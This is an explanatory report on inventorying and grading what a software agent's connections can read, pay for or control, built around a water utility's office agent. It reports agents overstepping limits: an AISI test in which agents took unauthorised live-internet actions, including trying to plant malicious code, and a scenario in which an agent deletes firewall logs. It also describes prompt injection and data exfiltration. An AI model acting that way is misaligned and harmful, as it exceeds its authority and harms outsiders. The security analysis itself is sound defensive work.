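# What a software agent can reach: reading information, making transactions and controlling equipment

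## What it means for software to read, transact and actuate

A software agent is a program that chooses and carries out a series of steps towards a goal. Most current agents run on a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, but unlike a plain chatbot they can also operate other software. How much an agent can do depends heavily on which software it can operate. Suppose a water utility uses an agent to help with office paperwork, and an engineer tells it that a pump at one of the stations is failing. The agent might look up the pump's maintenance history or order a replacement from the supplier. If someone has linked it to the station's control system, it might switch the pump off.

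*Reading* is obtaining information without changing the system that holds it, such as looking up the history. *Transacting* is making a change that others have a legal or contractual duty to honour, such as a payment or the order for the replacement. *Actuating* is sending a command that changes the state of physical equipment, such as switching off the pump. Each of these grades of access belongs to a connection, which is one tool, account or network path through which the agent interacts with an outside system. An agent with several connections can hold several grades at once. Its *reach* is the set of all outside states that it can observe or change through them.

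A good deal of office work falls under none of the three grades. If the agent corrects a misspelt street name in the pump register, or emails the station manager about the fault, it has changed something, yet nobody owes anybody money and no machine has moved. That is a *record change*: altering stored data or sending a message in a way that by itself neither binds anyone nor moves equipment. (The words "by itself" matter, since a person or another program may later act on the altered record.)

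An operation's grade depends on its effect, regardless of how it looks on screen. Emailing a supplier to ask for a quotation is a record change, but emailing to accept the quotation is transacting if the acceptance forms a contract. Raising the pressure at which a pump starts may look like typing a number into a form, but it is actuating if a controller (the industrial computer that reads sensors and drives a pump, valve or motor) uses that number as its target.

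### Tools, connections and credentials

A language model on its own produces text. It acts through tools, which are functions that the agent can call to read or change something outside itself. *AgentBound* (2025), a paper on securing agents, describes the cycle: the model writes a structured instruction, other software interprets it and runs the matching tool, and the result is added to the text that the model works from. In the utility's office, the model writes a request that names a lookup function and the pump's number. A program on the utility's server queries the maintenance database. The resulting rows are added to the conversation, and the model picks its next step. The model has no direct access to the database, and the surrounding software can block a request by not running it.

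A tool also needs permission from the system it connects to. A credential is a password, key or token that proves to the system which account the tool is using, and the account determines what the tool can do there. A purchasing tool may only let the agent browse the supplier's catalogue when it uses a guest account, but the same tool lets the agent commit the utility to paying an invoice when it uses the buyer's account.

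An agent can reach the same resource through different tools. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) gives the example of ChatGPT, which can access a user's Google Drive only if the user enables a dedicated Drive tool, a browser tool with the login details, or a code-running tool with access tokens. The browser and code-running tools are general-purpose, so their effects depend on where the agent points them and which accounts are open. The fact that an agent has a browser is therefore very weak evidence of its grade.

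### Where the distinction comes from

The distinction between observing and acting is older than language models. Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* defined an agent as anything one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) list this definition first of the seven they compare. The definition uses one word, "acting", for everything an agent does to the world.

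Layne and Lee (2001), in *Developing fully functional E-government*, proposed four stages of growth for online government. In the first, the catalogue stage, a government puts information online for people to look up. In the second, the transaction stage, it connects its internal systems to its website so that citizens can do business with it electronically. The last two stages integrate systems across levels and functions of government. The move from the first stage to the second is the move from reading to transacting, described from the government's side.

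Industrial engineers similarly distinguish monitoring machinery from controlling it. Utilities commonly run pipelines and pumping stations through an architecture called supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA). Operators watch readings from the field and send commands, such as new target values, to controllers that handle the moment-to-moment work. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, uses "operational technology" for both systems that detect a direct physical change and systems that cause one. Among the possible results of a disrupted network, it lists loss of view, where operators cannot tell what equipment such as pumps is doing, separately from loss of control, where they cannot change what it does.

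### The NIST taxonomy and its "action" class

In January 2025 NIST and its AI centre, CAISI, brought together about 140 experts to discuss how to classify the tools that agents use. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium* (2025) lists seven approaches that came up, including sorting tools by function, access, risk and how easily someone can monitor the effects. The participants did not settle on one, and NIST then developed two of the approaches into tables.

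The functional table has three classes. Perception covers ways for a model to take in its environment, such as databases, internet search and physical sensors. Reasoning covers planning aids, calculators and memory. Action covers ways for a model to affect its environment directly, in seven types: logging in, using a computer, running code, software extensions such as calendars, physical extensions such as robotic arms, contact with humans (such as phone calls) and contact with other agents. Stein adapted these classes to sort 177,436 published tools, and gives editing files, sending emails and steering drones as examples of action.

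That grouping is sensible for some purposes, because a tool that can change things needs checks that a search tool does not, but it is too coarse for judging consequences. Suppose the utility's agent makes the same sort of mistake three times: it edits the wrong line in a maintenance file, pays the wrong supplier and stops the wrong pump. A technician can restore the file from last night's backup without involving anyone outside the building. To recover the payment, the finance office has to deal with a bank and a stranger who now has the money. Stopping the pump lowers the pressure in some streets, and restarting it does not undo the hour that people spent without water. A file edit, a bank transfer and a drone command all count as "action", so a count of action tools does not distinguish these cases.

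NIST's other table classifies access by how freely a tool can write (read-only, constrained write, write) and by whether the agent works in a trusted or an untrusted environment. Its examples range from an agent that retrieves documents from a trusted store to one that operates a whole computer on untrusted material. This classification helps in assessing how likely hostile content is to steer the agent and how much the agent could then do, but it still doesn't distinguish between kinds of change. A tool that can only pay a single approved supplier and a tool that can only add calendar entries are both classed as constrained write. The workshop raised severity and reversibility under the risk-based approach, but neither table includes them.

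### Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy matrix

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define an agent's *efficacy* as its ability to perceive and causally affect its environment. They score it by combining the agent's degree of causal impact with the kind of environment it acts in. A constrained agent has few actions, or actions with small and local effects. An intermediate agent can make substantial and lasting changes, and a comprehensive one approaches full control of its environment. A simulated environment has fixed boundaries, and its operators can often reset it. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the outside world only through people who interpret its output and act on it. In a physical environment, it moves tangible things without a human in between.

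| Environment | Only observes | Constrained impact | Intermediate impact | Comprehensive impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

If the utility's agent can start and stop one pump, it is a constrained agent in a physical environment and scores E.3. An agent that advises the control-room staff, and whose advice leads them to make large and lasting changes, also scores E.3. Outside the observation column the scores simply add up: one step more impact is worth exactly one step towards the physical. Nothing in the argument for the matrix establishes that exchange rate, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel themselves say that the weightings may need adjusting and that speed, scale and reversibility might deserve dimensions of their own. They offer the scores as heuristics for use before deployment. (The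 column of zeros for observation is open to dispute, since an agent can do harm by reading alone.)

Payments are the bigger difficulty. An agent that sends money through a bank's automated interface fits none of the matrix's three environments. It is not in a simulation, no person interprets its output, as the matrix requires of a mediated environment, and it handles no tangible object, as a physical one requires. Yet Kasirzadeh and Gabriel motivate the scale partly by contrasting a financial adviser that recommends trades with one that executes trades worth millions of dollars. One could place such an agent by the criteria behind the three environments, which are how long a change persists, whether anyone can reverse it and what it does to others. By those criteria, a large payment probably belongs close to the physical row. But then "physical" is no longer the right name for the row, and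 transacting needs a grade of its own.

### Measuring control in bits

For a more exact measure of control, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point to *empowerment*, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), borrowed from the theory of communication. They treat an agent's actions as a message that it sends into the world, and its later sensor readings as the message that comes back. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

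*E* = max *I*(*A*; *S*)

*A* is the sequence of actions and *S* is the later reading. *I* is the mutual information between them, the average number of bits the reading provides about which actions the agent took. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions.

*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), the companion paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, illustrates empowerment with simple examples. If an agent can take a hundred different actions but always perceives the same result, it has no control and its empowerment is zero. If it can reliably bring about either of two states that it can tell apart, its empowerment is one bit. When every action has a single certain outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. An agent on an open grid that can step to a neighbouring square or stay put can end up on any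 of 61 squares after five moves, so its empowerment is log₂ 61, or about 5.93 bits. With a box nearby that the agent can push, empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits if the agent's sensor reports where the box is. Without that sensor, it is 5.93 bits again, even though the agent still pushes the box.

Like reach, empowerment measures what an agent could do, whether or not the agent ever does it, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) stress in an introduction also titled *Empowerment*. But it works badly as a way of grading connections, because it measures how many options an agent has and not how much each one matters. Suppose the utility's agent can only read, and can choose which of 1,024 different pump records to look at next. Its choice fully determines what it sees, so on the 2005 definition it has ten bits of empowerment, even though Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect the figure for observation-only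 agents to approach zero. An agent that can open or close the main valve and see the result has one bit, or none if no reading comes back from the valve.

The conversion to a scale is also unsettled. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put empowerment on a scale from 0 to 1, with cutoffs at 0.33 and 0.67 between constrained, intermediate and comprehensive impact. The original measure is in bits and has no fixed maximum, so converting it to that scale requires choosing a number to divide by. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026), which applies the measure to people working alongside a robot, gives one natural ceiling, which is the number of time steps multiplied by the logarithm of the number of available actions. Dividing by that ceiling would give the valve agent the maximum score of 1, because both of its actions work.

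### Reach, skill, autonomy and permission

One reason people call an agent powerful is its skill, meaning how well it picks and carries out its steps, but this has little to do with its reach. A strong language model in a chat window with no tools may plan the rebuilding of a pumping station in detail but cannot order the parts. A short script that holds the password to the station's control system has almost no skill, yet it can stop every pump there, possibly by accident. Skill does have some effect on reach, since a skilled agent will find uses for a code runner that a weaker one would miss. But Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that the profile of the same underlying model can vary hugely with the tools and environment its deployers give it.

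Autonomy is how far an agent acts without approval. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade it separately, from A.0, where the system depends entirely on the person or organisation it acts for, to A.5, where it performs all tasks with no oversight. Huang (2025), in *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, criticises a scale from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, for combining autonomy and the power to write on one axis. His counterexample is a fraud monitor that watches an organisation's payments around the clock and opens its own investigations. Nobody approves its queries, so its autonomy is high, but it can only raise a flag, not block a payment or change an account. The reverse case is an agent that can change records or settings but needs a person's approval for every action. Huang considers the monitor less risky because people may approve a malicious change without recognising it.

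That argument is also a reason not to lower a connection's grade for having an approval step. If a manager must approve each of the office agent's orders with a click, the agent's purchasing connection is still a transacting connection, and a manager with forty orders to approve may click without reading them. The click counts later, as a safeguard, in judging *leverage*, which is how much harm or change the agent could cause through its reach after safeguards and recovery.

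Permission, in the everyday sense, is a rule about what an agent is supposed to do. In computing, the word often means access that a system enforces, which is how NIST uses it in the table of read and write access. The utility may instruct its agent to order parts costing up to £500 while the account behind the purchasing tool has a limit of £20,000. The agent's reach is then £20,000, unless the supplier or the bank refuses the larger orders. An agent can also have permission without reach, as when a manager authorises it to stop a failing pump at night but nobody has linked it to the control system. Establishing an agent's reach requires checking its credentials and the limits that outside systems enforce, because its instructions record only its permission.

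## Listing an agent's connections and giving each a grade

Suppose the water utility's office agent has 40 connections. Judging by the tools' names, a manager might count 33 that read, 4 that change records, 2 that commit money and 1 that commands equipment. Testing what each connection can do changes the counts to 30, 5, 3 and 2. Four connections have changed grade, including one that can pay money out of the utility's bank account and another that can start and stop pumps.

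A reliable inventory of an agent's connections takes four steps: listing the connections, testing what each can change, grading each by its effect, and recording each one's limits, approvals and who can revoke it.

### Making the list

The agent's settings name the tools its developers installed, but they often omit some of the accounts those tools use and the systems the agent's computer can contact. The parts supplier, the bank and the control room are better sources for the accounts, because each can look up which logins it has issued to the utility. Someone also has to check which internal systems and internet addresses the agent's computer can contact. This check is most important for an agent that can run code, because code can use any open network path, even if nobody has installed a tool for it.

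One tool may need several rows. In *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, Khoo, Foo and Lee give the example of the connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It lets an agent both read other people's proposed changes and commit its own code. The utility lists a tool separately for each account if the effects differ, so the parts supplier appears once under the guest account and once under the buyer's account. The total of 40 therefore depends partly on how finely the utility splits its tools.

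A list also goes out of date. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five other national cyber agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, includes an invented example. A company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and checks the permissions only at launch. An intruder who takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow can then alter contracts and approve payments. The minor tool would probably have looked harmless on a list of names. The six agencies recommend a registry of approved agents, which staff periodically compare with the agents actually running. They also recommend a registry of outside components, since some tools load new software while they run.

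### Testing what each connection can change

The tester should use the agent's own credentials on the agent's own computer, because a different account or network may have different access. Many banks and suppliers offer a practice version of their service in which payments and orders have no effect. The tester can use it to check whether the system refuses an order above the stated limit. The result applies to the live service only if the settings match, so the tester also needs to compare the account's role on both.

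To find out whether the agent can stop a pump, the utility's engineers can look up which commands the controller accepts and try them on a spare controller on a workbench. They should not test this on a pump that is supplying a street. If no test is possible, the cautious course is to base the grade on the most that the credentials and documentation could allow, and to mark it as untested.

Testing a tool is a much better way to learn what it can reach than reading its description. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a company gives an agent write access across its computers so that it can install software updates. A user outside the privileged IT group asks it to install an update and clean up the firewall logs, and it deletes the logs. The name "update tool" accurately described the agent's purpose but didn't show how much its write access allowed it to do. The Australian Cyber Security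 Centre and its partners also warn that agents tend to choose tools with persuasive descriptions, which gives publishers a reason to make their descriptions persuasive.

### Grading by effect

Many connections have several effects. For example, a login that can pay bills can usually also read the bank statement. To count each connection once, the utility files it under the last effect it allows in this order: reading information, changing records, making transactions, controlling equipment. It notes any other effects beside the entry. The order is for filing and does not rank harm, since reading every customer's medical exemptions could do more harm than ordering a box of gaskets.

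The grade for editing a record depends on what people are obliged to do, or machines are programmed to do, when the record changes. If the agent notes in the pump register that a bearing is worn, a technician reads the note and decides whether to visit. This is a record change because nobody is obliged to act. If the agent could edit the bank details in the supplier file, and the accounting software pays the account listed there every Friday, the edit would be transacting. Editing a controller's target pressure is actuating because the controller is programmed to adjust the equipment to reach that target.

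Tracing the consequences of an edit could go on indefinitely, so a sensible place to stop is the first person who is free to decide otherwise. The technician has that freedom, even if she nearly always trusts the register, but a clerk whose job is to release every payment on the list does not. If the finance office telephones suppliers to confirm new bank details before the Friday payments, that call is an approval. Like a manager's click, it belongs in the register as a safeguard and does not change the grade from transacting.

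### Four connections with misleading names

The utility installed a browser so that the agent could look up spare parts, and the manager graded it as a reading connection. A finance clerk later used the same browser to check whether a payment had gone through, and saved the login. The agent can now fill in the bank's payment form, so the connection counts as transacting as long as the session stays open or the saved password works. What it can pay depends on the bank. If the bank requires a code from the clerk's phone before it pays anyone new, the agent alone can pay only existing payees. A view-only login would stop the agent from paying out of the account, but the browser would still do more than read, since the agent could use it to submit forms on other websites.

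The "report builder", which the manager also counted as reading, is a code runner. It produces the monthly figures by running short programs that the agent writes. On the same computer, someone had left a file with the password for the equipment gateway, a machine that passes commands to 12 pump and valve controllers. The code runner had an open path to the gateway and could have used the password to send commands, so its grade was actuating, although it had only ever added up meter readings. The utility deleted the file, changed the password and blocked the path. The code runner can still write files in one folder, so its grade is now record change. The agencies' general advice is to replace long-lived passwords with credentials that expire when the job is finished. If the utility had done this, the file would have contained nothing useful.

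The agent can control pumps through its calendar tool, although the calendar looks like the most harmless of the four connections. Planners at one pumping station enter start and stop times in a shared calendar, and the station's control software reads it every ten minutes and runs the pumps accordingly. The agent's calendar tool is for arranging meetings, but its account can edit every shared calendar in the company. The agent can therefore use the tool for actuating, by moving an entry in the pump schedule, as well as for record changes such as moving a meeting. As an example of overly broad access, the six agencies describe a calendar assistant that can see everyone's meetings instead of only those of the person who asked. If the account were restricted to the user's own calendar, the agent could not reach the pumps through this tool.

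Some requests that look like reading have side effects. When the agent fetches the latest alarms from a pumping station, it also marks them as acknowledged, and the alert software then stops paging the engineer on call. That connection should be graded as a record change, and the register should say what the change leads to. Lookups can also cost money. If a credit agency charges £4 for each report, the utility pays for every request, so the connection should be graded as transacting, with a low limit. A tester can detect side effects by comparing the outside system before and after a lookup, and by checking the monthly invoice for charges.

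### Recording limits, approvals and revocation

The remaining 30 connections do only read. They include the maintenance history, tank levels, customers' billing records and the parts supplier's public catalogue. The other ten are these:

| Connection | Grade by name | Grade after testing | Limits and approvals | Who can revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump register | Record change | Record change | Cannot delete entries | Records manager |
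| Maintenance log | Record change | Record change | Can add entries but not edit old ones | Records manager |
| Staff email | Record change | Record change | Mail server refuses outside addresses | IT manager |
| Alarm feed | Reading | Record change | One station's alarms | Control-room manager |
| Report builder | Reading | Record change | One folder, no path to the gateway | IT manager |
| Parts supplier, buyer's account | Transacting | Transacting | £20,000 an order; a manager approves each | Head of purchasing |
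| Contractor bookings | Transacting | Transacting | £2,000 a booking | Head of purchasing |
| Browser with bank login | Reading | Transacting | £5,000 a day, existing payees only | Finance director |
| Shared calendar with pump schedule | Record change | Actuating | One station | Control-room manager |
| Equipment gateway | Actuating | Actuating | 12 controllers | Control-room manager |

Staff email is graded as a record change only because the mail server blocks outside addresses, so the agent cannot use it to accept a supplier's quotation.

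A limit belongs in the table only if the agent cannot change it. For example, an order limit doesn't count if the agent's own account can change it on a settings page. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend that operators prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges. They also say that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval.

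Even if someone is named who can revoke a connection, the revocation may not take effect at once, because some systems check an agent's permission only when it starts up. The agencies illustrate this with a customer-support agent that keeps using stored authorisations after an intruder has taken over one of its components. They recommend checking permission at every request. The utility can test for this delay by withdrawing each login during a trial and timing how long the agent can still use it.

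### Stein's survey of public tools

Grading 40 connections by hand is feasible, but grading every published tool that way is not. Stein used a language model to grade tools for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside software. An MCP server is a small program that offers an agent one or more tools. Stein started with 73,338 possible servers from GitHub and Smithery, a registry of MCP servers. He removed duplicates, repositories with no stars from users, and entries that were not working servers with clearly defined tools. That left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, published between November 2024 and February 2026.

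Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, sorted each tool into NIST's classes of perception, reasoning and action, using the tool's name, description and required inputs. To check the results, 14 people with master's or doctoral degrees in machine learning labelled random samples without seeing the model's answers. They agreed with the model on 81% of the perception, reasoning and action labels. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.7. They agreed with the model on whether a tool was general-purpose or narrow only 72% of the time, with a kappa of 0.3.

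| Class | Share of tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Over the 16 months, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of monthly downloads, and from 21% to 71% among servers from registered companies. Stein attributes the rise mostly to general-purpose tools that operate a browser or a whole computer. About 94% of general-purpose server downloads involved the ability to act, whereas 95% of downloaded perception tools worked in a constrained setting, such as a single company's data service.

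The download figures count installations, so a server counts once whether the person who installed it uses it a thousand times or never. They omit ready-made connectors in chat products and tools that run on remote computers. Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers to download data, and he treats one installation as one use of every tool on the server. Someone who installs a browser server just to read web pages therefore also raises the count for its clicking and typing tools. He suggests that the data may mainly show what developers are trying out.

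Downloads are also very concentrated, with 13 servers accounting for 79.3% of the total on one of the two registries he used. Mislabelling a single popular server could therefore shift the shares noticeably. The direction of the trend is probably right, since the change is large and also appears among the companies' servers. The figures show that developers increasingly install tools that can act, but they are weak evidence of how often agents use those tools.

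The data leave out private tools, such as the utility's equipment gateway and most software that companies write for their own use, because these don't appear in public repositories. Software development and other IT work account for 67% of the published tools, while only 664 tools on 59 servers support industrial or agricultural processes. That small number is weak evidence about how many agents can command equipment. Stein regards his results as a lower bound and expects the method to stop working if agents come to write their own tools as they need them. The share of new servers with signs of help from AI coding agents rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Tools that agents write for themselves are less of an obstacle for a single organisation, because they still can't reach beyond the accounts and network paths available to the agent.

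Stein looked at payments separately, on a scale that comes closer to grading by effect:

- 0: no payment function
- 1: shows information about payments
- 2: creates a payment request or link
- 3: makes payments through a third party such as PayPal
- 4: makes payments directly, for example in cryptocurrency

In this report's terms, level 1 is reading and levels 3 and 4 are transacting. Level 2 is usually changing a record, as with a payment link, which the recipient can ignore. Six human checkers agreed with the model's scores 83% of the time, with a kappa of 0.42. Stein reports that the number of servers that can execute payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

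That is a 34-fold increase, but the total number of public tools grew 36-fold over the same period. The comparison is rough because servers and tools are different units, but it gives little reason to think payment functions were spreading faster than other functions. The count could also be too high or too low. It could be too high because the caption to Stein's chart describes the series as servers with any payment tools, which would include some that only display invoices. It could be too low because the instructions to the model give a score of 0 to a server that can run any command and control the mouse and keyboard, since payments are not its focus. The utility's browser would score 0 for the same reason.

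### Grading by capability or by privilege

The Agentic Risk & Capability (ARC) framework, which comes mainly from GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, assesses agents by what they can do rather than by which tools they use. Khoo and colleagues, who proposed it, argue that many search tools do the same job, that a single connector may do several jobs, and that rules for each product would soon be obsolete. They list 13 capabilities, from planning to code execution. A developer declares which ones a system has, looks up the associated risks in a shared register, and scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood. Risks above the organisation's thresholds require safeguards.

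In one of the paper's two worked examples, a research assistant that searches the web and writes reports has 38 applicable risks. With thresholds of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, 10 remain, and these call for 17 safeguards. In the other, a coding agent that builds and deploys simple web apps has 48 applicable risks, of which 25 remain. Part of the difference comes from the coding agent's lower likelihood threshold of 3, so the totals of 10 and 25 can't be used to compare the two agents' power.

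One of the 13 capabilities, Business Transactions, covers exchanges of money, services or commitments with outside parties and matches transacting almost exactly. Others span more than one grade, such as File & Data Management, which includes both reading a database and altering it. No capability is specific to physical equipment, even though the framework mentions that tools can allow an agent to control devices. A developer at the water utility would have to declare the equipment gateway under Other Programmatic Interfaces, the same category as software that uploads files. The impact score could still reflect the danger, but only if whoever fills in the form already knows that the gateway connects to pumps.

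Khoo and colleagues also argue that systems with more capabilities are inherently riskier, particularly if those capabilities have a significant impact. The impact matters more than the number of capabilities. An agent with a large budget whose only outside capability is Business Transactions can cost its owner more than one that can search, draw, transcribe and converse.

The six-agency guidance starts from privileges, meaning what an agent's accounts allow. The agencies advise operators to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to require a person's approval where an error would have serious consequences. Their examples are resetting a system, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. They also suggest dividing work among agents with separate roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator". They do not define the roles, but an "Actuator"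 presumably carries out actions of any kind, which is broader than what this report means by actuating. If the utility's agent were split this way, the agent with the 30 reading connections could not make payments or switch anything.

A register of grades can be used with either method. It supplies the facts that an ARC impact score depends on, and an operator can use it to decide which actions to classify first. The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which goes further than any grading scheme. If the utility followed that advice, it would not connect its office agent to pumps at all.

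### Reach on paper and reach in fact

A register compiled in good faith can still be wrong about what an agent can reach. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported an incident in one of its own cyber security evaluations. In 10 of 122 runs of a security challenge, agents took actions on the live internet that nobody had authorised, directed at real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

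*UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the most serious case was an attempt to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no resulting harm, according to its technical paper (quoted in Willison, 2026). AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, although the activity had gone on from 25 to 28 July.

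AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that block misuse. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* notes that neither model is on sale in the configuration AISI tested. Because these conditions were unusual, the incident is poor evidence of how often an ordinary office agent would do such a thing. It is more useful for showing how to establish an agent's reach, because the task was a test exercise but the open network connection extended to the rest of the internet.

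Someone who had watched only a handful of the 112 uneventful runs could easily have concluded that the agents had no way to affect outsiders. Trials show how an agent tends to behave, but they don't reveal connections it happens not to use. The failed attempts show that the agents could send something out, but they don't establish that the agents could change the systems they targeted.

An agent can also reach less than the register lists. The contractor may have closed the utility's booking account, or an engineer may have unplugged the gateway during repairs and never reconnected it. Checking such entries wastes people's attention, but nobody watches a path that is missing from the register. If the register lists "parts websites" for the browser, someone should try to open an unrelated site from the agent's computer. If the page loads, the entry should read "the whole internet".

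## Judging what read access allows

The 30 reading connections in the water utility's register supply information but cannot alter a record, spend money or move a pump. The harm they can do therefore depends on what the information is and who ends up with it. Eleven provide equipment data, such as tank levels and maintenance history. Six provide customer data, including billing records, and five provide internal documents. The other eight read outside websites, such as the parts supplier's public catalogue.

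### What an agent can obtain by reading

Some information is valuable by itself. A contractor's sealed bid is worth money to a competitor until the deadline passes, and a customer may have told very few people about the illness behind her medical exemption. People accidentally leave passwords in documents, and those passwords may give access to payments or machines. A settings file that lists the company's servers identifies systems that the agent has never contacted. A procedures manual describes how a process works, including when staff check the alarms and who approves changes. The register uses the word "reading" for all of these, so each entry should also record what kind of information the connection can return.

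Nobody can reverse a disclosure the way a technician can restore a damaged file from a backup. Copying leaves the original in place, so its owner may never notice, and an owner who does notice cannot check that every copy is gone. The best remaining option is to make the information useless. Changing a password takes minutes and replacing a passport takes weeks, but a medical history cannot be replaced. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists earlier Australian breaches of both replaceable and irreplaceable information. In 2022, a breach at the mobile operator Optus exposed data on 9.5 million customers, including passport numbers. Two months later, a breach at the insurer Medibank compromised personal and health claims data for about 9.7 million people.

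Volume also matters. Suppose the utility has 20,000 customers. A clerk who opens 30 accounts a day would need more than two years to see them all, whereas an agent making one request a second would need under six hours.

Harmless records can also become revealing when combined. Say the 20,000 customers live on 250 streets, 80 to a street, and the agent can read a table that omits names but gives each account's street, opening month, water use and payment history. If the accounts opened evenly over ten years, there are 120 possible months, and the chance that none of a customer's 79 neighbours shares her month is (119/120)⁷⁹, or about 52%. For roughly half the customers, then, the street and month together match only one account. Anyone who can read the table and remembers when one of those families moved in can find out how much water they use and whether they pay their bills.

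Equipment records can reveal a weak point in the same way. The maintenance log might show that one of a station's two pumps is away for repair until Friday. Tank readings might show that the district has six hours of water in reserve, and a planning document might show that a hospital depends on the station. Each record is routine, but together they show that one more fault before Friday could leave a hospital without water.

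### Why "read-only" access is seldom only that

An agent reads from another computer by sending it a request, and the request itself contains information. If the office agent searches a supplier's website for a bearing and includes the station's name and the word "urgent", the supplier finds out which station is in trouble. Willison (2025) warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that any tool able to make a web request can pass stolen data to whoever runs the receiving server. Loading an image or offering the user a link to click can do the same. A catalogue search still counts as reading because it doesn't change the catalogue, but the register should note that the request leaves the utility's network.

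An agent may also follow instructions that an outsider has put in an email or web page it reads. A language model receives its user's instructions and the documents it reads as one sequence of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish which sentences come from someone entitled to instruct it. Willison named this problem *prompt injection*. He lists more than a dozen products in which it had exposed users' data by June 2025, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The vendors fixed almost all of these cases promptly, but usually by closing the route through which data could leave, so the models could still follow an outsider's instructions.

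Filters meant to block hostile text have a poor record. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, tested 12 published defences against attackers who could keep adjusting their attacks. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, reports that the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original evaluations had found rates near zero. A group of 500 people competing for $20,000 in prizes defeated all 12.

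### Safe methods on the web

The web has a formal definition of a read-only operation. Browsers and servers communicate through the Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP), in which every request specifies a method, such as GET to request a page, POST to submit information or DELETE to request that the server remove something. The current standard is RFC 9110 (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, eds., 2022). Its definition, as reproduced in Infusionsoft's *HTTP Methods*, classes a method as *safe* if its meaning is essentially read-only, so that the client neither requests nor expects any change on the server. GET is safe, but POST and DELETE are not.

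This definition concerns what the client asks for and doesn't guarantee how the server will behave. thoughtbot's *HTTP Safety Doesn't Happen by Accident* quotes a caveat from the previous version of the standard that a server may still respond to a safe request in ways that are harmful or not entirely read-only. The side effect is often trivial, such as a line in the server's log (an example from MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)*). Fetching alarms from the utility's feed has a more serious side effect, because it also marks them as acknowledged.

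A method that is safe in this sense can still disclose private information. A GET request, for example, can contain private text in the requested address. IETF's *The HTTP QUERY Method* (2025), a draft from the body that publishes the web's technical standards, proposes a method that sends a block of content to the server and still counts as safe. If the utility restricts its agent to safe methods, it will prevent many accidental edits on well-built websites, but the agent could still send the billing records outside the company.

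### Bell and LaPadula's confidentiality rules

Computer scientists worked on this problem long before the web existed. In the 1970s David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula, who were working at the MITRE Corporation for the US Air Force, set out rules for computers that hold secrets of different levels. Each program *s* has a clearance *L*(*s*), and each file *f* has a classification *L*(*f*). The two central rules are:

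- *s* may read *f* only if *L*(*s*) ≥ *L*(*f*), so no program reads above its clearance.
- *s* may write to *f* only if *L*(*s*) ≤ *L*(*f*), so no program writes below its clearance.

Suppose the utility has just two levels, with a public website and confidential billing records.

| Agent's clearance | Read website | Write to website | Read billing records | Write to billing records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
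| Public | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Confidential | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

It looks odd that an agent with public clearance may add to billing records that it cannot read. But the rules protect only secrecy, and adding a line reveals nothing, even if it makes the records wrong. (Other rules have to protect their accuracy.)

The ban on writing down exists because a program run by an honest, cleared employee could still contain hidden instructions to copy secrets into a public file. The rule blocks the copy regardless of the program's instructions, so it is well suited to agents that a stranger's text can steer.

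A web request sends text to an outside server, so it counts as writing to a public place. An agent cleared for billing records therefore could not search the supplier's catalogue or, on a strict reading, email a customer her own bill. Bell and LaPadula exempted trusted programs from the writing rule, but an agent that may follow instructions in a stranger's email is a poor candidate for that exemption.

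### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Two 2025 tests for agents are less strict. They allow an agent to hold private data and send messages out, as long as no hostile text can reach it.

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three is vulnerable to data theft. A single tool can provide all three. GitHub's connector, for example, could read public reports that anyone might have written, open private code and publish changes. Willison advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid the trifecta altogether. He is deeply suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because he considers 95% a failing grade in security.

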